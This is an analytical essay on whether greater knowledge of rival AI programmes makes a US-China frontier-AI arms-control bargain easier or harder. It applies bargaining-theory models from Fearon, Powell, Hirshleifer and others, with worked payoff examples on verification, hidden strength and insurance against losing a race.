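# Does knowing more about rivals' AI programmes make an arms-control bargain easier or harder?

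## What states may know about each other, and what counts as a bargain

Arms control is an arrangement between rival states to limit the weapons they build, test or use. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who wrote one of its founding texts in 1961, described it as cooperation between potential enemies. Some researchers and officials now want to extend it to frontier AI, the most capable systems that anyone can build at a given time. The most ambitious proposals are for a pause, in which the United States and China would both stop developing stronger models for some years while safety research continued.

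The US and Chinese governments are some way from that. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but that this was unrelated to the two countries' competition (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

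Any government that considers a pause has to do so with incomplete situational awareness. The phrase here covers what a state knows about its rivals' AI programmes, about the dangers and rewards of the technology, and about whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. (Machine-learning researchers use the same phrase for a model's knowledge of its own situation, which is a different subject.)

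Two governments could find it harder to agree the more they know about each other's AI programmes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals between great powers are possible only while neither knows which of them would win a race. Once one side can see that it will win, it has little reason to share anything, so full transparency could destroy the deal. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, however, that states would refrain from building superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, if each could check that the other was refraining too.

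These two arguments are compatible because one favours ignorance about who is ahead and the other favours transparency about who is cheating. Forethought makes both, since its power-sharing deal would later depend on each side being able to observe the other's capabilities.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The most familiar kind of knowledge about a rival is its relative strength. This includes the capability gap (how far the leading programme is ahead of the follower), the number of advanced chips each side has, and how fast each side is improving. A government uses this knowledge to estimate how it would fare without a deal.

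Knowledge of the danger and the prize concerns the technology more than the rival. Both governments may lack good estimates of how likely a race is to end in a catastrophe that hurts everyone, and of how much the winner would gain if it did not. Each also has to guess what the other believes, since a leadership that thinks advanced AI is easy to control will take risks that a frightened one would not. Karl Mueller makes the related point that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

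Compliance is a narrower question. Once there is an agreement, each party wants to know whether the other is keeping it, for instance whether a particular data centre is training a model that the agreement forbids. In principle, an inspector could answer yes or no and disclose nothing else.

Technical secrets are details that would help a rival copy, attack or overtake a programme, such as training methods, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), chip designs and weak points in a site's defences. A state wants its rival's secrets whether or not there is a deal, and it wants to keep its own.

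In practice, checking a rival's compliance also reveals something about its capabilities. An inspector who enters a data centre to look for forbidden training will also see roughly how many chips are inside, and may see how the operator has connected them. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) describes the technical problem of arms control as how adversaries can prove their compliance without making themselves easier to spy on.

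### Before and after signing

The effect of learning a fact about a rival depends on when a government learns it. Suppose one government discovers that the other has a cluster of 200,000 advanced chips. If it finds this out during negotiations, it will think its rival is stronger than it had believed, and may have to offer better terms. If it finds this out a year after both sides promised to stay below 100,000, it knows that its rival has broken the agreement.

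Strength, danger and prize matter most before signing, because they determine whether a government wants a deal and on what terms, while compliance matters most afterwards. But compliance also matters before signing, since a careful government will ask how much it will be able to see once the treaty is in force, and may refuse a treaty it would otherwise like if it expects to see too little. Inspections can also reveal new facts about strength after signing, which might lead one party to regret the terms it accepted.

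States can learn about each other from negotiations even when they produce no treaty. Former US officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This gives Washington a reason to attend, but presumably also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says.

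### Vague, one-sided and late knowledge

States nearly always know some but not all of what is happening in each other's AI programmes. Their knowledge can be incomplete in several ways, which need different remedies.

A government's knowledge is vague when it can narrow the truth only to a range. For example, an intelligence agency has vague knowledge of the capability gap if it can say only that the rival is between three and twelve months behind.

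Knowledge is one-sided when one government has it and the other does not. Each government normally knows facts about its own programme that the other does not, and one may also have better intelligence sources than the other. More accurate estimates for the better-informed government would not help the other, which needs disclosure or better intelligence of its own.

Complete and accurate information about a rival can still arrive too late to be useful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms that cannot see each other's internal capabilities for a fixed period, until those capabilities are deployed. They suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The detection lag is the time between a rival's action and the moment the other side learns of it. It must be shorter than the response window, the time in which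 a response would still do some good. If a secret programme needs six months to overtake a paused rival, even an infallible report in the eighth month comes too late to prevent that.

### Unknown, private and public information

Formal models usually simplify all this into a few clean cases. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish unknown, private and public information about capabilities. One can picture each country's strength as a number in a sealed envelope:

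- Under unknown information both envelopes stay shut. Neither country knows the other's strength, and neither knows its own.
- Under private information each country has opened its own envelope and keeps the number to itself.
- Under public information both envelopes lie open on the table, and each country can see the other reading them.

A government can be in the unknown case even if it can count its own chips. Its strength in a race depends on what those chips will produce, and the developers of a new technology are often unsure of that.

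In the public case, it matters that each government sees the other reading, because two governments can have the same information without its being common knowledge. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose American spies have copied the true figures for China's computing power. Both governments now have the same numbers, but Beijing does not know that Washington has them and may keep exaggerating. Washington cannot easily challenge the false figures, because doing so might expose its source.

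A government also cannot be sure which of its secrets its rivals already know. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that states are deeply uncertain about what their competitors know, and gives the example of Volt Typhoon, an intrusion into critical US infrastructure that went unnoticed for years until 2023.

If country A will pause only when it expects country B to pause, and B reasons the same way about A, then A needs to know what B expects A to do as well as what B intends. A might learn this from an inspection report that both sides receive openly, but not from a satellite photograph that it keeps secret.

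### Two dilemmas in one table

A small table of payoffs makes the idea of a bargain precise. Countries A and B each choose whether to pause or advance their frontier programmes. The figures measure how good each outcome is for each country, all things considered. They come from an illustration in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 2.5, B: 2.5 | A: 0.6, B: 3.2 |
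| **A advances** | A: 3.2, B: 0.6 | A: 1.0, B: 1.0 |

Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one races while the other pauses, the one that races has achieved a breakout and gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6.

A does better by advancing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing, a gain of 0.7. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing, a gain of 0.4. B has the same payoffs, so this is a prisoners' dilemma: both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

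An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a country that stopped alone would lower its payoff from 1.0 to 0.6. If both countries show restraint, either could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium.

The game changes if an unanswered breakout is worth 2.0 instead of 3.2, perhaps because the government that breaks out fears losing control of what it builds. If B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, because 2.5 is more than 2.0. If B advances, A still prefers to advance, because 1.0 is more than 0.6. There are now two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both advance. The game has become a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to pause if and only if it expects the other to.

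The difference is clearest when a country is unsure what its rival will do. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pause. Pausing is worth 2.5*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) to A on average, and in the trust dilemma advancing is worth 2.0*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 4/9, so A will pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above about 44%. Evidence that raises A's estimate from 30% to 80% would lead it to pause instead of advance.

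In the prisoners' dilemma, the same evidence would be useless or slightly harmful. Advancing is worth 3.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*), which exceeds the value of pausing by 0.4 + 0.3*q*. That margin is positive for every *q* and grows with *q*, so A's incentive to advance increases as it becomes more certain that B will pause.

Much therefore depends on which game the governments are in. Katzke and Futerman believe that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it would risk war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic checks at home. They note that states need less confidence in each other the better mutual restraint is compared with mutual racing, and conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Their conclusion depends on governments seeing the dangers that way. A leadership that expected to control its superintelligence and use it to dominate its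 rivals would face payoffs closer to those in the original table.

### Outside options, bargaining ranges and commitment

A country's outside option is what it expects to get without a deal. In the table this is 1.0, the value of an unrestrained race. Mutual restraint gives each country 1.5 more, so both prefer the deal to the race.

The bargaining range is the set of deals that every side prefers to its outside option. Suppose the countries can use a treaty to shift value between them, for example through chip exports or a promised share of future benefits. Mutual restraint produces 5.0 in total, and A and B would each accept any share above 1.0. The range therefore runs from deals that give A just over 1.0 to deals that give it just under 4.0.

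Relative strength affects each state's outside option, which is what it expects to get without a deal. If A were far ahead, it might expect 2.8 from a race and B only 0.4. A would then reject a simple mutual pause worth 2.5 to each. There would still be a bargaining range, because restraint is worth 5.0 in total and the race 3.2, but B would have to compensate A. B may not do so if it does not know how strong A is.

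A wide bargaining range may not produce a quick agreement, because it leaves more to argue over. Weisiger describes a tension between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best terms. Governments worry that if they look too eager for arms control, the other side will demand concessions on other issues.

A bargain can also fail even when it lies well inside the range. In the prisoners' dilemma, both governments could know every number in the table, agree that 2.5 beats 1.0, and sign a pause, yet each would still gain 0.7 by secretly breaking it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party will later gain by breaking it, even though nobody is hiding anything when it is signed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a sceptic who regards AI arms control as extremely unstable because the reward for breaking out, and the fear that others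 will do so, are too great. Knowledge of compliance can help. If A breaks the pause and B discovers this in time to restart its own programme, A gets the 1.0 of a mutual race instead of 3.2, which is less than the 2.5 it would have had by complying.

Commitment problems can also develop slowly. Suppose A signs a treaty worth 2.5 to it when its outside option is worth 1.0, but the outside option will rise to 3.0 within two years as A's chip industry grows. B can foresee that A will then want to leave. Even if inspectors reported A's growing strength with perfect accuracy, B would have no assurance that A would stay.

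## Hidden strength and why negotiations fail

Two governments may both prefer a deal to a race and intend to honour it, yet never agree on terms because neither knows how strong the other is. This is the classic argument that more knowledge makes a bargain easier.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight. War is costly, so if both sides could foresee the result, they could agree to it in advance and avoid the cost. In his model, two states want to divide something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer any peaceful division that gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*. This bargaining range has width *a* + *b*, so a deal that both prefer to war exists whenever fighting costs anything. The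 same reasoning applies to an AI race, as long as racing is costly and the countries can divide the prize.

Disagreement about who would win can leave no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon gives the example of two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If both know the odds are even, a fight is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer an equal split. But if each is certain of winning, each thinks a fight is worth $80 and will accept nothing less, and $100 is not enough to satisfy both.

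Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds. So if two rational governments disagree about who would win a war, at least one must know something the other does not. In early 1904, for example, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in Asia and knew how much its own army had improved in the previous decade. Russia did not know how much the Japanese army had improved. It made no serious concessions, and Japan went to war.

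Fearon is unsure how often hidden strength causes wars. If it often did, diplomatic records should show leaders becoming less confident of victory when an opponent refused to back down. He knew of no clear example, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that disagreements about strength may more often arise because analysts interpret the same complicated evidence differently. That could easily happen with AI, since two governments might agree on how many chips each has but disagree about what those chips will produce. Exchanging more data might not resolve that disagreement.

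### A worked example

Suppose two countries can either agree on how to share the future benefits of AI, worth 1 in total, or race for all of them. If they race, each side loses 0.15, whoever wins. One country, the proposer, makes a single offer, and its rival either accepts or races. Assume for now that both would keep any deal they made.

The rival knows whether it is weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning a race, or strong, with a 0.7 chance, but the proposer does not. A race is worth 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to a weak rival and 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 to a strong one, so these are the smallest shares they would accept.

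| | Rival is weak | Rival is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers 0.15** | Deal. Proposer: 0.85, rival: 0.15 | Race. Proposer: 0.15, rival: 0.55 |
| **Proposer offers 0.55** | Deal. Proposer: 0.45, rival: 0.55 | Deal. Proposer: 0.45, rival: 0.55 |

The proposer can guarantee a deal by offering 0.55, but it then keeps only 0.45. If it offers 0.15, it is gambling that the rival is weak. If it estimates the probability of that as *w*, the gamble is worth 0.85*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*) on average, which is more than 0.45 when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off, in which a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the proposer.

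If *w* is 0.6, the gamble is worth 0.57, so the proposer makes the low offer. A race then happens whenever the rival is strong, which is 40% of the time. If the rival's strength were public, the proposer would offer 0.15 to a weak rival and 0.55 to a strong one. Both would accept, so there would never be a race. The proposer would get 0.69 on average instead of 0.57. This gain of 0.12 is the 40% chance of a race multiplied by 0.30, the total value the two countries lose in a race.

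The rival gains nothing from this transparency, because a weak one gets 0.15 and a strong one 0.55 either way. If *w* were 0.3, the proposer would be more cautious and offer every rival 0.55. There would then be no race to prevent, and a weak rival would lose 0.40 if the proposer discovered its weakness. In this model, full knowledge of strength prevents races only where the proposer would otherwise have gambled on a low offer. Elsewhere it just gives the proposer a larger share.

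Hidden strength does not always lead to a race, even when the proposer gambles. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether war breaks out in a given case partly depends on chance. At *w* = 0.6, a proposer that makes the low offer still gets a deal 60% of the time.

### Why claims of strength are hard to believe

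A strong rival that receives a low offer would like to tell the proposer that it is strong, but a weak rival would like to make the same claim. If the proposer raised its offer from 0.15 to 0.55 whenever it heard this claim, every rival would make it, and the proposer would learn nothing. Fearon proves more generally that if talk does not itself affect either side's payoffs and the proposer does not pick its demands at random, the proposer makes the same demand whatever the other side says, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

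In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it was true, and their foreign secretary had already predicted some bluster from St Petersburg.

A state can make its claims more credible by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army. These signals are costly, though, and some make war more likely. In AI, a state might similarly build an enormous computing cluster to show that it can, which would accelerate the race the negotiators were trying to stop.

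### Proving strength

Sometimes a state can prove its strength without giving up much. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had refused earlier demands and suspected a bluff. He asked to see the Confederate forces, and a Confederate general let him ride along their lines and count the artillery positions. Wilder then surrendered without another battle. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives this as one of several cases in which commanders or diplomats credibly revealed their strength while giving up almost nothing.

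If a rival can prove its strength, staying silent can also reveal it. Suppose a rival's chance of winning is 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and it can prove the true figure for free. A rival at 0.7 will do so, because otherwise the proposer will assume it is about average. Once the proposer expects this, it will infer that a silent rival is at 0.6 or below, which gives a rival at 0.6 a reason to prove its figure too. The same reasoning applies to 0.5 and then 0.4, until only a rival at 0.3 stays silent and the proposer knows that silence means 0.3.

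Economists call this unravelling. They usually credit it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981 about sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. If unravelling held for AI programmes, governments would need only a trusted way to prove their strength. They would not have to force each other to disclose it, because any government that declined would look weak.

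Unravelling depends on strong rivals wanting to prove their strength. In the worked example above, a strong rival gets 0.55 whether it races or accepts a deal, because the proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps everything the two countries save by not racing. If they instead split the saving of 0.30 equally, a strong rival would have a good reason to prove its strength, because it would then get 0.70.

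Even then, the rival might keep quiet if disclosure would reduce its chance of winning. Suppose its 0.7 chance depends on a secret training method, and would fall to 0.5 if the proposer learned of the method and responded to it. If the rival hides the method and races, it expects 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. If it discloses the method, a race becomes worth 0.35 to each country, and splitting the saving from not racing equally gives each of them 0.50. The rival therefore prefers to hide the method and race. If disclosure had lowered its chance only to 0.6, a deal would have given it 0.60, and it would have disclosed.

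In Lindsey's model, a state that reveals its capabilities also helps its opponent choose the right strategy against them. Weak states have a similar reason for secrecy. In 1943 the Allies had no realistic alternative to invading Sicily, but they pretended to have a large army ready to attack Greece, and Germany diverted some of its forces from Sicily.

Lindsey shows that war can also happen when a state overestimates its opponent, whereas in the standard account only underestimation leads to war. A state that overestimates its opponent should be more willing to make concessions, but it may also waste resources defending against attacks that the opponent could never carry out. If it wastes enough, the opponent will prefer to fight.

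### Deliberate ambiguity

Some governments deliberately keep their rivals uncertain about what weapons they have. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, perhaps because ambiguity deters attackers without inviting sanctions or a regional arms race. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses both cases to introduce a model in which inspections can make a country more likely to arm.

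In the model, a small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme and whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. The small power does not know which of three types it faces: a dove, which will not attack; a hawk, which will attack regardless; or an opportunist, which will attack if it finds the small power unarmed but not if it finds it armed.

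Suppose the small power's rival has a 40% chance of being a dove, a 40% chance of being an opportunist and a 20% chance of being a hawk. The small power loses 10 in an attack if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 2 and is sure to succeed. (These illustrative numbers are not from Baliga and Sjöström.) If inspectors always reveal whether the small power is armed, hawks and opportunists attack it when it is unarmed, so it has a 60% chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 6. Only hawks attack it when it is armed, which lowers the expected loss to 1.2. The programme therefore reduces the expected loss by 4.8 and costs only 2, so the small power always arms.

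Without inspections, the big power has to make the same choice whether or not the small power is armed. If the chance of attack is 50%, weapons reduce the small power's expected loss from 5 to 3, and this saving of 2 equals their cost. The small power is therefore indifferent between arming and not arming, so it is willing to arm only some of the time. The possibility that it has armed deters some opportunists.

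The big power may benefit from this, since it faces an armed opponent less often. But the small power does worse than under inspections, where it would lose only 3.2 in total, including the cost of the programme. Baliga and Sjöström find that the small power can do worse because some opportunists mistakenly attack it when it is armed.

Unravelling can fail in this model because having weapons may also be evidence of a leader's intentions. There is a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy" and might, for instance, share the weapons with terrorists. If the big power would take a display of weapons as a sign of this, an armed leader with ordinary aims may prefer to hide them. The model also has a full-disclosure equilibrium, so whether such a leader hides or reveals the weapons depends partly on what each side expects the other to infer.

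These results do not apply directly to a treaty between two large AI powers, because the model has one established power and one that is deciding whether to arm. But a similar problem could arise. If a country that is behind in AI expects inspectors to expose its weakness and its rival to exploit it, it may hurry to catch up before the inspectors arrive.

Ambiguity can also be useful when a country has several rivals. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with two enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Proof of either condition would reassure one enemy and provoke the other. Weisiger thinks a serious crisis in Ukraine could convince Russian policymakers that Russia gains from American uncertainty about its nuclear arsenal.

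A single thorough exchange of information before negotiations may not fix these problems. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model states that start with no private information. Each invests in military capacity before bargaining and has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much, even though this creates a risk of war.

Suppose a country always armed heavily and its rival always made concessions in response. The country could then save money by secretly not arming, and still get the concessions. But if the rival expected the country to stay unarmed and offered it little, the country could gain by secretly arming. Predictable behaviour would therefore be hard to sustain, and new uncertainty would appear after each round of disclosure. Lindsey reports that Meirowitz and Sartori also find that the outcome is peaceful if states can reveal their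 capabilities perfectly.

### When using a secret gives it away

Governments also have to decide how far to act on what they know. Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns worked on gradual disarmament under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They considered negotiators who did not know what an agreement would be worth, even to their own side, and had to learn this from what the other side did. Their papers became the foundation of the theory of repeated games with incomplete information. In these games, players play the same game repeatedly while knowing different things about it (Renault, 2018, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*).

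In *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) write that a rational player with better information must weigh using it for an immediate gain against concealing it to preserve a long-term advantage.

In a simple game, country A knows which of two research routes will lead to a breakthrough, while country B thinks each is equally likely. Every year A pursues one route and B blocks one. A gains 1 at B's expense if it pursues the right route while B blocks the other. B sees which route A pursued but not what A gained.

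If A pursues the right route in the first year, it has an even chance of gaining 1. But if B knows that this is A's strategy, B learns which route is right and blocks it from then on, so A's total expected gain is 1/2. A could instead toss a coin every year, as though it knew nothing. B would then learn nothing, and A would gain 1/4 a year on average. Both strategies yield the same expected total after two years, and from the third year A does better by ignoring what it knows.

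In other games A should use its knowledge immediately. Suppose A knows which route is dangerous, and loses 1 only if both countries take that route. A can take the safe route every year and never lose anything. B will work out which route is dangerous but cannot use this to hurt A.

Arms-control negotiations are also repeated, so a country may worry that its behaviour in one round will reveal its strength before the next. A weak country that accepts poor terms in a minor agreement on chips may expect poor terms in a later treaty on frontier models. It might therefore reject the chip agreement even if the deal would otherwise be in its interest. This makes it harder to build trust through small deals first, at least if those deals reveal strength.

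### Hidden strength in AI

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to AI. He thinks governments can estimate each other's data-centre capacity from satellite images and public sources, but it is far harder to tell from outside what algorithms a data centre is running or how capable the resulting models are. He expects this to become harder still as developers keep their best models for internal use, although a country with spies in the leading project would still have a decent idea.

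Delaney concludes that common knowledge of frontier capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, other things being equal. He is not confident, because a country that learned more about its rival's programme might become more alarmed. The worked example partly supports both views. A proposer that knew its rival's strength would never cause a race by offering too little. But a proposer whose estimate *w* is 0.4 makes the generous offer, and would gamble instead if an imperfect intelligence report raised *w* to 0.6.

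He considers commitment a bigger problem than private information. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no one else could meaningfully constrain it. It could then break any earlier promise, and other countries might go to war to stop it from gaining that advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%, since even a superintelligence would struggle to eliminate other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

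### When nothing is hidden

This disagreement about the size of the advantage matters because Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything. In a simple example, the prize is a flow of benefits worth 1 a year, and a race permanently destroys 30% of it. Country A has a 0.3 chance of winning a race today, but everyone knows this will rise to 0.8 next year and stay there.

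If B races now, it expects 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 a year. If it waits, it could get at most the whole prize this year and 0.44 a year after that, because from next year A could get 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 a year by racing and will accept no less. B will therefore race now if it cares enough about later years.

Both countries would prefer a permanent deal giving A 0.4 a year and B 0.6 to a race now, which is worth only 0.21 a year to A. But A cannot commit to accepting 0.4 once it can get 0.56 by racing. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the surplus from avoiding a fight. Here the annual amount A can secure by racing rises by 0.35, more than the 0.30 that a race destroys. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, B would wait, because it could then expect 0.58 a year.

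Better information about A's programme might even prevent a deal that B would have accepted if it had not known A was about to get stronger. Powell makes a related point about the 1930s, when Britain made concessions to Germany while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As Britain learned more about his aims, it became less willing to satisfy them, and war became more likely. A government that discovers its rival will never accept a tolerable AI treaty might similarly stop negotiating and race harder.

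Powell's condition takes the shift in power as given, but countries often cause such shifts deliberately. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of a paper he wrote with Alexandre Debs, argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments. If a rival can see a state's decision to invest, it can deter the investment by threatening preventive war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace always prevails when such decisions are perfectly transparent. On this view, transparency could prevent some of the shifts that make deals impossible, provided that rivals learn of them early enough to respond. Such early detection seems more plausible for the construction of a giant data centre than for an algorithmic discovery that lets a country do far more with the chips it already has.

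## Not knowing who will win as a reason to agree

In Fearon's model, uncertainty about strength blocks a deal because one side knows something that the other does not. When neither side can tell who would win a race, uncertainty can make a deal easier, because each side has a reason to insure itself against losing by agreeing to share the benefits of AI. Forethought thinks full transparency could destroy such a deal, because reliable news of who was going to win would remove the reason to insure.

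### How a forecast can destroy insurance

Suppose two farmers own land that suits different weather. One will harvest 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry year, and the other will do the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, both would gladly agree to split the harvest, so that each is sure of 50 sacks. But if a perfect forecast of a wet year comes before they agree, the first farmer has no reason to share. The forecast doesn't change the total harvest, but the farmers can no longer insure each other.

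Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, made this argument about a market in claims to corn that pay out under different conditions. He assumed that people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Such people would pay an informed outsider to stay silent until they had finished trading. Economists now call this the Hirshleifer effect.

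A forecast does the farmers no harm if it comes after they have made a binding promise to share, because the promise already settles who gets what. Before then, a public forecast might still be worthwhile if they could switch to seed that suits a wet year, since the harvest might increase by enough to make up for the lost insurance. In AI, discovering that a popular training method is unsafe might be useful in this way, since every developer could switch to a better one, whereas discovering that one country is a year ahead mostly affects who gets what.

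Private news is worse for everyone except the person who has it. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, each person owns claims to 200 units of corn if one event happens and 80 units if another happens instead. Someone who secretly learns that the first event is coming can sell the 80 worthless claims to neighbours and use the money to buy about 133 more claims that will pay out. The whole gain comes at the neighbours' expense.

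### Insuring against losing an AI race

Suppose two countries race for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each country values an amount *x* at the square root of *x*, so 100 is worth 10 to it and 25 is worth 5. This makes the countries risk-averse, because each extra unit matters less than the one before. An even chance of winning is worth 5 on average, the same as a sure 25, so each country would accept any sure share above 25. The two minimum shares add up to 50, which leaves the other 50 as the gain from a deal.

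More generally, if the leader wins with probability *p*, a race is worth 10*p* to it, the same as a sure 100*p*². To the follower, the race is worth as much as a sure 100(1 − *p*)². Subtracting both sure amounts from 100 leaves 200*p*(1 − *p*), the width of the bargaining range.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Gain from a deal | Gain from a deal if racing has a 20% chance of ruining both |
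|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 68 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 | 63 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 | 48 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

With a 90% chance of winning and no danger of ruin, the leader refuses an equal split but would accept 81. The follower would be much better off with the remaining 19 than in a race, which is worth only 1 to it. So a deal is still possible, although on far worse terms for the follower.

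News can hurt both countries even if they still reach a deal. Suppose they start with even odds and could each be sure of 50 by signing now. If they wait, a forecaster will name the winner with 90% reliability, and they will split the gain of 18 from a deal equally, giving the favourite 90 and the other country 10. Each has an even chance of being the favourite, and it values that gamble the same as a sure 40, so waiting leaves each 10 worse off. Waiting for a perfect forecast would leave each 25 worse off, because there would be no deal and each would face an even chance of 100 or nothing.

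If racing also has a 20% chance of ruining both countries, a country that is otherwise certain to win has an 80% chance of getting 100. This is worth 8 to it, the same as a sure 64, which leaves 36 to share. Knowing who would win removes the insurance motive, but not the gain from avoiding a danger that both countries face. The winner would still refuse an equal split, since 64 is more than 50, unless the chance of ruin were at least about 29%.

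The danger also makes a perfect forecast less harmful. If the countries split the remaining 36 equally, the winner gets 82 and the loser 18. Before they know who will win, each country values that gamble the same as a sure 44, only 6 less than the 50 it could have had by signing early.

### The veil of uncertainty

In 1985 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan used similar reasoning to explain how people can agree on a constitution. They argued that people agree more easily on general rules than on particular decisions because it is harder to predict whom a general rule will favour, a condition they called the veil of uncertainty. A dairy farmer would probably oppose a cut in the support price of milk, but he might accept a permanent rule against government interference in any price, since its effect on his income is less clear.

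The name echoes John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Brennan and Buchanan instead describe real people with ordinary interests, who know who they are but agree on fair rules because they cannot foresee where they will end up.

One of their examples resembles a race for dominance. In it, a rule picks one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being that citizen, but almost everyone would reject the rule, because they could lose far more under someone else's arbitrary power than they could gain from having it.

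The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea into the study of international agreements. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he asked why states set up lasting arrangements for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. He drew his examples mainly from natural resources and the environment. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he wrote that the veil of uncertainty arises from anything that makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect the participants' interests over time.

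On this view, negotiators can write a treaty in a way that makes each side less certain whether it will gain or lose from it. A ban next year on models larger than today's biggest would have fairly predictable effects on the leader and the follower. A permanent rule that whoever first builds superintelligence must share the proceeds would leave both less sure whether they would pay or receive. But a longer agreement also gives each side more time to discover that it would have done better without one.

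Uncertainty does not always produce agreement. Fisheries are highly uncertain, and coastal states have had authority over the waters near their shores for decades, but many have failed to prevent overfishing. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* attributes much of this failure to disputes within those states about who should get what. One possible explanation is that people can know who would benefit from a rule without knowing how many fish there are. The owner of a large trawler knows that quotas based on past catches would suit him, however many fish there are.

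### Agreeing early about AI

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for an early agreement that anyone who builds superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. Each developer would give up little by committing in advance to share enormous gains, because it has only a small chance of ever earning them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to the United States and China. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits of superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them, and so might sign a deal before either knows who will win. With the square-root values used above, a 20% chance of 100 is worth the same as a guaranteed 4, which is a fifth of the guaranteed 20 that the deal would provide.

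The size of the prize strengthens this argument. According to a calculation in the same paper, capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would increase human energy use more than a billionfold. A government guaranteed a fifth of such wealth might see little reason to gamble for the rest, at least if wealth was its goal.

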